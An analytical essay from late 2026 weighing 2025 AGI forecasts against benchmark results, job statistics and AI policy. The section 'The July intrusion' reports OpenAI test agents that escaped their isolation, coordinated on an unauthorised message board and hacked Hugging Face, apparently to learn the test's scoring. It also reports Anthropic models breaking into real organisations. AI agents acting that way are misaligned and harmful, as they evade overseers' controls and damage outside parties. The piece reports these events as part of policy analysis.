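Forrester, a consultancy, says in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that the ten points Marcus used against Huang come from that bet. If so, his count went from none to one or two in a few days. Forrester also accuses him of moving the goalposts, because several of the ten describe something closer to superintelligence. Marcus had already co-written a different definition with Hendrycks, Song and colleagues. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides human cognition into ten broad abilities and gives each one 10% of the total score. In March 2025 he had also accepted Buchanan's definition.

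The complaint is partly fair, because a critic with three definitions can usually find one that a new model fails. But Huang changed definitions too, and Marcus at least published his. Anyone can check a model against a list of ten tasks, which isn't possible with the claim that "AGI has arrived".

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, runs the best-known test with AGI in its name, and Astra had just done extremely well on it. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, as writing that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI.

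### Why the claim settles so little

Like other insider testimony, these claims are weak evidence if the speakers would probably have made them even if AGI hadn't arrived. Nvidia sells the chips and OpenAI sells the model, and both gain if customers believe that AGI has arrived. Huang had also made the claim once before, about systems that he admitted couldn't build a company like his. Suppose there was a 90% chance that some company would claim AGI by the end of 2027 if AGI had arrived, and a 60% chance if it hadn't. The claim then multiplies the odds that AGI has arrived by 90/60, or 1.5. A reader who started at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) should move to about 14% (odds of 1.5 to 9).

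OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. To test the claim properly, someone could list the kinds of paid work that make up most of the economy, have people and the model do samples of each, and count how often the model won. The launch figures that Business Standard lists are scores on separate tests of particular skills, and adding them up would not show whether the model meets the charter's definition.

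For the same reason, this correct forecast is weaker evidence for Roose's view of AGI than it looks. He knew the companies well and predicted what one of them would say. Someone who thought AGI was fifty years off could have made the same prediction out of cynicism.

### Klein's window

Klein spoke on 4 March 2025, so "two or three years" means between 4 March 2027 and 4 March 2028. As of early December 2026, that window hasn't opened, and it closes in about fifteen months. He also mentioned the end of Donald Trump's second term, a looser deadline of 20 January 2029. According to *Understanding AI*, Buchanan forecast transformative AI before the end of the decade, which is looser still.

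Marcus answered within a day and used the same period, so the two forecasts are unusually easy to compare, but his is riskier. Suppose "I think they're right" means 70% and "almost zero" means 2%. If AGI arrives by March 2028, Klein will have given that outcome 35 times the probability that Marcus did, and Marcus's number would be hard to defend. If it doesn't, Marcus will have given that outcome 98% and Klein 30%, a ratio of only about 3 to 1.

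If AGI hasn't arrived by March 2028, that would therefore show that Klein was probably overconfident, but not that "almost zero" was right. A cautious reader who had put the chance of AGI by then at 10% would have given this outcome 90%, and a single outcome barely distinguishes that forecast from Marcus's 98%.

People judging these predictions would also have to agree on whether AGI had arrived. The definition that Klein's callers used is more helpful than most because it can be checked against how well a model does ordinary computer work from start to finish. The most famous test results of 2026 don't measure this.

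### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its test, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI agent into simple turn-based games with no instructions. The agent has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to win. Human testers have solved all the games.

When the test came out in March 2026, no leading model scored even 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the scoring makes low marks likely. Testers compare the model with the second-best of ten people playing each game for the first time, and the score for a level is

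(human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%, not 10%. A model that solved every level but needed 26% more actions than the person would score about 63%.

That is roughly one of Astra's scores. It got 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% on another. A harness is the software that passes a model the state of the game, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember between moves. On the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, uses features of OpenAI's own system to preserve the model's internal reasoning between moves and condense long histories instead of cutting them off.

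Constantin (2026) argued that *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. But OpenAI had run its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same two features a little earlier (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*), so the two models can be roughly compared.

| Model | ARC Prize's own harness | With retained reasoning and condensed history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
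| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI produced Sol's higher score itself, and the settings may not match exactly. Still, changing the model added about 55 or 62 points, depending on the harness, and changing the harness added about 31 or 37. About a third of Astra's score comes from the harness, and most of the rest comes from the model.

The standard harness is fairer for ranking models from different companies, because each gets the same help. The adapter seems fairer for judging what a system can do, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago, and it would be odd to rate a machine below humans because testers had wiped its memory. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, objects to harnesses built for this test or containing knowledge of it. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, if the company reports them and their cost.

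In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which it had a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The first score largely reflected the intelligence of the person who wrote the harness.

Astra's score on ARC Prize's test was more impressive than OpenAI's handling of it. Live Science, following Fortune, reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave the score as 98.6%, while the public page gave 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with small changes until a better score turns up. A fairly mild explanation is that OpenAI apparently swapped one result for another, since ARC Prize's results show that Astra got 98.6% at its highest reasoning setting and 99.9% at a lower one. OpenAI was still choosing the best of several results. It also changed Astra's published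 hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% after the launch and then changed it back, which is harder to explain.

The speed of improvement may matter more than the final score. In July 2026 Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called Sol's 7.8% both scandalously bad and scandalously good, since it was about twenty times the previous model's score. He said that if the trend continued, the test would be saturated by the end of the year. On the adapter, saturation took about two months. By that measure, a test designed to expose what AI lacked had lasted less than half a year. As with Hofstadter and chess, though, the games may have required less general intelligence than their designers thought. ARC Prize itself says a perfect score is not proof because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

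### Tidy problems and untidy work

Astra also scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. In both mathematics and ARC's games, a computer can tell whether the answer is right. 80,000 Hours explains that this matters because companies train reasoning models by having them attempt a hard problem many times and reinforcing whatever they did when they succeeded. That works well if software can mark millions of attempts. It is much harder for a task like organising a conference, because nobody can tell for weeks whether the attempt went well, and by then it isn't clear which decision was responsible for the result.

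METR's time horizons measure something closer to a job, but most of the tasks involve software. At a 50% success rate, METR put the horizon at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Testers need plenty of tasks that a model fails to find the length at which it starts failing half the time, and they are running out of them.

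A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, a little over ten times 16 hours, so reaching it would take about 3.4 doublings. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, but 196 days since 2019. If the trend continued from March 2026, the faster rate would give month-long tasks by about January 2027 and the slower one by about January 2028, both roughly in line with what Klein's callers predicted.

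A model still fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon. It would complete three such tasks in a row only one time in eight, a record few employers would accept from a worker. 80,000 Hours adds that longer horizons came partly from letting models think for much longer, and that by early 2026 some agents cost about as much per hour as a human engineer. That objection weakens quickly with time, because the price of a given level of ability has been falling fast. OpenAI spent $4,500 a question to pass an earlier ARC test in late 2024 and matched the result a year later for $11 a question.

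The scores for ordinary computer work are the ones that bear on Klein's forecast, and they are lower. By OpenAI's own figures, which Business Standard reports, Astra managed:

- 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, up from Sol's 65.7%
- 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic professional tasks
- 41.4% on AutomationBench, where the model has to carry out a business process with many steps

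A score of 100 on these tests does not represent human performance, since people make mistakes on such tasks too. Independent results were more mixed. According to Live Science, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra no better overall than the older Sol at launch. It ranked Astra well below Sol on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and found it worse at customer support and at reasoning across long documents. These results fit Marcus's launch-day prediction that Astra would do best where answers can be checked.

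Newer models have narrowed the gap without closing it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) covers the version that OpenAI released on 17 November. OpenAI says this version answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test that requires finding the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports. If every question were equally hard, that would mean getting about 91% right on a single attempt, because 0.91⁵ is about 0.625. An analyst who gets nine figures in ten right is useful, but an employer would still want someone to check the work because they wouldn't know in advance which figure was wrong.

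Longer and messier tests exist, but they are odd. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes simulated vending-machine businesses, a group of agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Models still struggle with tasks like these. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. If the gap is only a lag, Klein's callers could be a year or two early but otherwise right. But the deeper cause may be that today's models mostly don't improve during their first months in a job, as people do. 80,000 Hours found little visible progress on that problem in 2025.

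### How belief moved in between

Klein and Roose published when expectations for AGI were near their peak. The first reasoning models had come out a few months before and could do things at which earlier models had failed badly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, usually more cautious than his rivals, was talking about AGI in three to five years. Roose found it implausible that anyone who regularly used these systems for serious work could conclude that they had plateaued.

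By August many people had concluded something like that. Wallace-Wells wrote in the same newspaper that calling AI a "normal" technology would have been contrarian a year earlier but now seemed closer to conventional wisdom. Altman had promoted GPT-5 as a kind of Death Star, but reviewers were underwhelmed. Altman conceded that AI was in a bubble. Eric Schmidt, who had wanted to bet on AI to solve climate change, now argued that Silicon Valley should stop obsessing over AGI and find uses for the tools it already had.

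80,000 Hours gives several technical reasons for the change of mood. The hope had been that models trained on mathematics and code would get better at everything else too, and mostly they didn't. More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seems to have come from giving them longer to think. Companies could raise thinking time from nothing to a minute, but there weren't enough chips in the world to keep multiplying it. Toby Ord's estimate was that the new kind of training might be a millionth as efficient, for the same computing power, as the old kind. (The data behind that figure were thin, and the episode's own update says it could be too pessimistic.)

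The mood turned again in the last days of 2025, when a new consensus formed among technology commentators on X that AGI had already arrived, according to RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions*. Updates to Claude Code had prompted it. Andrej Karpathy, who had called AI agents "slop" in October, called them "alien tools" two months later. In early February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released major models on the same day, and 80,000 Hours had to update an episode on why everyone had become so pessimistic, which it had recorded only weeks earlier.

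On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for the first general AI system followed the mood, but at a distance.

| When | Expected date | Time still to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | About 6½ years |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | Nearly 8 years |
| Late July 2026 | October 2032 | A little over 6 years |

Over nineteen months, Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date for AGI fifteen months later, so they thought it was only a few months closer than when they started. Their outlook shifted twice in that time, and many new models came out. The predicted date is some distance from Klein's window, though the Metaculus question uses its own definition of a general AI system.

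The technology seems to have been steadier than opinion about it. An index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests, put GPT-5 on the recent trend, so people who took it as proof of a plateau were judging it against Altman's publicity. 80,000 Hours suspects that both swings in opinion went too far. It attributes the second to models crossing a threshold of usefulness. Hardly anyone uses a tool if a person has to redo half of its work, so a modest improvement can bring in many new users who feel that everything has changed. Wiblin reviewed the evidence of acceleration again in July 2026 and found it less decisive than it first looked.

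This is a problem for columns that rely on the mood of a particular month. People called Klein at a moment of unusual excitement, and six months later some of them might have given him a later date. Wallace-Wells wrote when the mood was the opposite, and his account of the new conventional wisdom was out of date by the following winter. But he had hedged by comparing AI to self-driving cars, which disappointed their boosters for years before they started spreading through American cities. He also ended by warning readers not to be too confident that anyone had a clear idea of what was coming.

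Forecasters who made numerical predictions were fairly accurate. 80,000 Hours describes a study of predictions that people with short timelines made at the start of 2025. On average, their predictions about test scores were about right. Their big mistake, unexpectedly, was to underestimate revenue. They thought the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $16 billion, and it reached $30 billion.

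The critics have changed their dates too. In an article cited by 80,000 Hours, the policy researcher Helen Toner pointed out that longstanding sceptics such as Marcus and Yann LeCun used to think an AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, if it ever came. By 2025 they were saying about ten years. Roose used nearly the same date as his fallback when he wrote that people should prepare even if AGI came in 2036.

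## Has the disruption come, and were governments ready for it?

In their March 2025 interview, Klein told Ben Buchanan that policy conversations about AI start with the claim that perhaps the most transformative technology in human history will arrive in two or three years. Then someone asks what to do about it, he said, and "things get a little hazy". Klein understood Buchanan to mean that the Biden administration had done very little to hold AI back, since its measures were voluntary and it had asked companies only to share safety data. Klein wondered whether officials weren't thinking creatively enough or whether it was too early.

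Buchanan answered that a government has to understand what it is doing before it acts, so a full plan would have to wait. In the meantime, he said, limits on exporting advanced chips were "a robustly good thing that we could do early", because they would buy time. He also said that new bodies such as the AI Safety Institute would give the next administration something to build on when it had to decide how much to regulate.

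Waiting to understand AGI is sensible if it is a decade away, but if it is two or three years away, the wait could take up most of the time left to prepare. Buchanan's patience is easier to defend because he was less sure than Klein about when AGI would arrive.

Timothy B. Lee, who had tested Deep Research on his readers, raised the same problem on 14 March 2025, the day Roose's column came out. In the subtitle of his Understanding AI article, "Nobody knows what to do about AGI", he asked what taking AGI seriously would mean. It could mean nationalising a laboratory, retraining office workers or approving data centres faster, and a government that did one of these might make another harder.

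AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* is harsher, arguing that talk of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI already affects their citizens. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a forum held in the US Capitol in September 2025, partly to identify "no-regrets" steps, which are worth taking whether or not AGI is near. Looking for such steps was a good response to Buchanan's difficulty, but the forum came six months after the columns, and policymakers were still asking what the steps were.

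### What has happened to jobs

Klein thought tools like Deep Research were bound to affect the labour market. This is easier to check than any claim about AGI, because the American government counts jobs every month. In November 2026, employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). One bad month is weak evidence, but Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) give figures for a longer comparison.

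| Period | Average monthly change in US jobs |
|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | +491,000 |
| 2023–2024 | +166,000 |
| 2025 | +9,700 |
| Twelve months before November 2026 | +67,000 |
| November 2026 | −6,000 |

Hiring almost stopped in 2025, when most AI agents were still clumsy, and picked up in 2026, when they had become much better. If AI were the main cause of the slump, hiring should have been stronger in 2025 than in 2026. Hindustan Times blames the 2025 slump on uncertainty over Donald Trump's trade policies.

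Unemployment also fell, from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% a year later, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026) puts the number of unemployed people at 6.9 million, down from 7.8 million. Over the same year, the labour force, which is everyone working or looking for work, shrank by about 1.04 million. The change in the number of people with jobs was therefore roughly

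−1.04 million + 0.9 million ≈ −0.1 million

So unemployment fell because the labour force shrank, while the number of people with jobs stayed about the same. The separate survey of employers, however, shows a gain of about 800,000 jobs. Economists say retirements and tighter immigration may have reduced the labour force. IBTimes UK warns that the monthly figures can't establish why people left or rule out AI as a minor cause.

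AI's most visible effect on total employment so far has been to add jobs. Spending on data centre construction was running at an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier. This is partly why factories and construction firms, which had cut jobs in 2025, added nearly 200,000 between them in the first ten months of 2026. But Klein's callers were talking about work done behind a computer, where employment trends are mixed. REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* (2026) reports that finance had lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025. Employment in information and professional services, which also involve a lot of computer work, hardly changed in November.

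### Young workers and slow adopters

The best evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns young workers. In August 2026, Stanford's "Canaries" study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is compatible with the title of the update, which begins "No Widespread Displacement". If two million young people would otherwise work in these occupations, a 19% shortfall would be 380,000 people, or about 0.2% of the roughly 164 million Americans with jobs, and would barely show in the national figures.

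The gap may have other causes. American firms nearly stopped hiring in 2025, which hurts people looking for a first job most. Comparing young workers with their peers accounts for a slump that affects everyone equally, but not one that is worse in particular industries. Software companies, for example, may have cut back after hiring too many people in 2021 and 2022. If similar firms had cut junior jobs equally whether or not they used AI, that would be stronger evidence that AI wasn't the cause. Klein's expectation would be much better supported if the firms using AI had cut many more.

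Most American firms still weren't using AI. The share that told the Census Bureau they used it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years to reach half. Large companies were moving faster. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, found in August 2026 that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

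These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organisations change much more slowly than models do. They also show why testimony about jobs needs as much care as testimony about AGI. At the start of 2026, Newport criticised a Times op-ed in which Sal Khan, the founder of the online school Khan Academy, predicted that AI would displace workers on a scale many people don't yet realise. As one example, Khan wrote that someone had told him agents were "capable" of replacing 80% of call-centre employees. Newport responded, "says who?" Even if the claim was true, a company would still have to decide to replace its employees, and then deal with the customers whose problems the software can't solve.

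### The July intrusion

A stronger case for the columnists' warning came from computer security. Hugging Face is a website where programmers share AI models and data. These were the main events there in the summer of 2026:

- 11–13 July: intruders broke into Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- 20 July: OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.
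- 18 August: OpenAI said it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks.
- 26 August: OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on what had happened.

OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

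OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely culprits a week after the attack ended, by which time the victim had already gone public. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during earlier, badly configured tests dating back to April. These incidents harmed outsiders, but fell far short of the catastrophes some columnists feared in 2023. The harm didn't depend on whether the systems were AGI, which supports Roose's recommendation to improve cybersecurity no matter when AGI arrives.

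The American government had only just started to act on cybersecurity before the July attack. In May 2026, Trump postponed an executive order on AI that he was about to sign. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes the delay to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump signed a similar order on 2 June. It gave federal agencies 30 days to prioritise defending their systems and to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get better security tools.

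The executive order was voluntary for AI companies. Developers could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before they released it to trusted partners, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*. The original draft had allowed 90 days. Officials had settled the details by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

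A review before release wouldn't necessarily have prevented the July intrusion, because the agents did the damage while a company was testing them. Europe's rules have a similar weakness. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the European Commission can use its own powers to evaluate a model only once the model is on the market. Both systems rest somewhat on the assumption that AI is dangerous mainly after it is sold, but an agent with internet access can harm strangers before its maker has decided whether to sell it.

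### Promises and laws

After the summer's incidents, the White House chose another voluntary measure, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), lists the companies' promises: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. The controls cover training as well as deployment, so they address the July problem more directly than a review before release does.

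But nobody can enforce the accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Its first deadlines had also not yet arrived in early December. According to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January.

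The best argument for voluntary commitments is speed, since six companies can sign one in an afternoon and AI changes faster than most laws. But a company under pressure to release a model can break its commitments. Rivals who meet to agree on standards may also face antitrust lawsuits, and Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs had already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI down. A law requiring the same controls would leave the companies less to negotiate among themselves.

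Congress hadn't passed such a law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in summer 2026, would require developers of the largest models to report incidents and undergo independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

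Individual states passed binding laws, often despite federal opposition. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Connecticut's governor still signed a broad AI law in 2026, although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it. Illinois required safety audits, and California created a process for approving AI auditors.

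| Measure | Does it bind AI companies? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | No, only federal agencies | In effect |
| White House Accord | No | First deadlines at the end of the month |
| FRONTIER Act | It would | A bill, with the sponsors divided |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Yes | Main duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

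Binding rules can also be weak. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024, but in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. A privacy group complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act also predates the 2025 columns, but a July 2026 law postponed many of its duties while adding bans on some AI-generated sexual imagery. A company that did not have to meet a standard until 2028 was not much more constrained in 2026 than one that had only signed an accord.

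### How far the warning was right

The claim about readiness has held up fairly well, although Roose put it too strongly when he wrote that no level of government had a realistic plan. Colorado and the EU had at least written laws. Whether those plans were realistic is another matter, since both governments retreated before the main duties took effect. At the federal level, Klein's complaint that everything was voluntary would have needed little editing in December 2026. Joe Biden had brokered voluntary safety commitments with AI companies in 2023, and three years later Trump brokered some more. (Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which is one way to prepare for it.)

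Buchanan's successors did make the decisions he had left to them, but one was to loosen the chip controls, a policy he thought was robustly good and would buy time. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell some of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. By the following May, Lau and colleagues report, officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and in November the government tightened a related rule on renting chips abroad.

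Buchanan's reason for having no plan has become weaker too. By late 2026, legislators had plenty of specific proposals, from compulsory shutdown switches to a ban on superintelligence, and most of those for frontier models included audits or incident reports. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel where a Utah Republican, a technology lobbyist and a privacy advocate all agreed that AI needed more oversight, but disagreed about who should provide it and whether a federal law should override the states. The Republican, Doug Fiefia, objected to a provision that would block some state rules for three years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Klein had complained in 2025 that nobody could explain what to do, but by late 2026 the bigger obstacle was getting people to agree on it.

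Plans for workers were less advanced. Senator Mark Warner had proposed a fund for retraining, and he and a Republican colleague wanted a commission to look for ways to help people as the job market changed, but neither proposal had become law. This lack of preparation had done little harm so far, because there was no sign of mass job losses by December 2026. A columnist who expected them by then was wrong, but Klein and Roose hadn't set a date. If AI turns out to have caused the gap among young workers and the gap spreads to older ones, the stable employment figures of 2026 will look like the early part of the disruption that Klein expected. If the gap closes when hiring recovers, trade policy and the after-effects of the 2021 hiring boom will be better explanations.

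It is also too early to judge the accord. In early December the companies still had until the end of the month to hire its auditors, who would have to notice something like 1,200 agents using a message board that nobody knew about.
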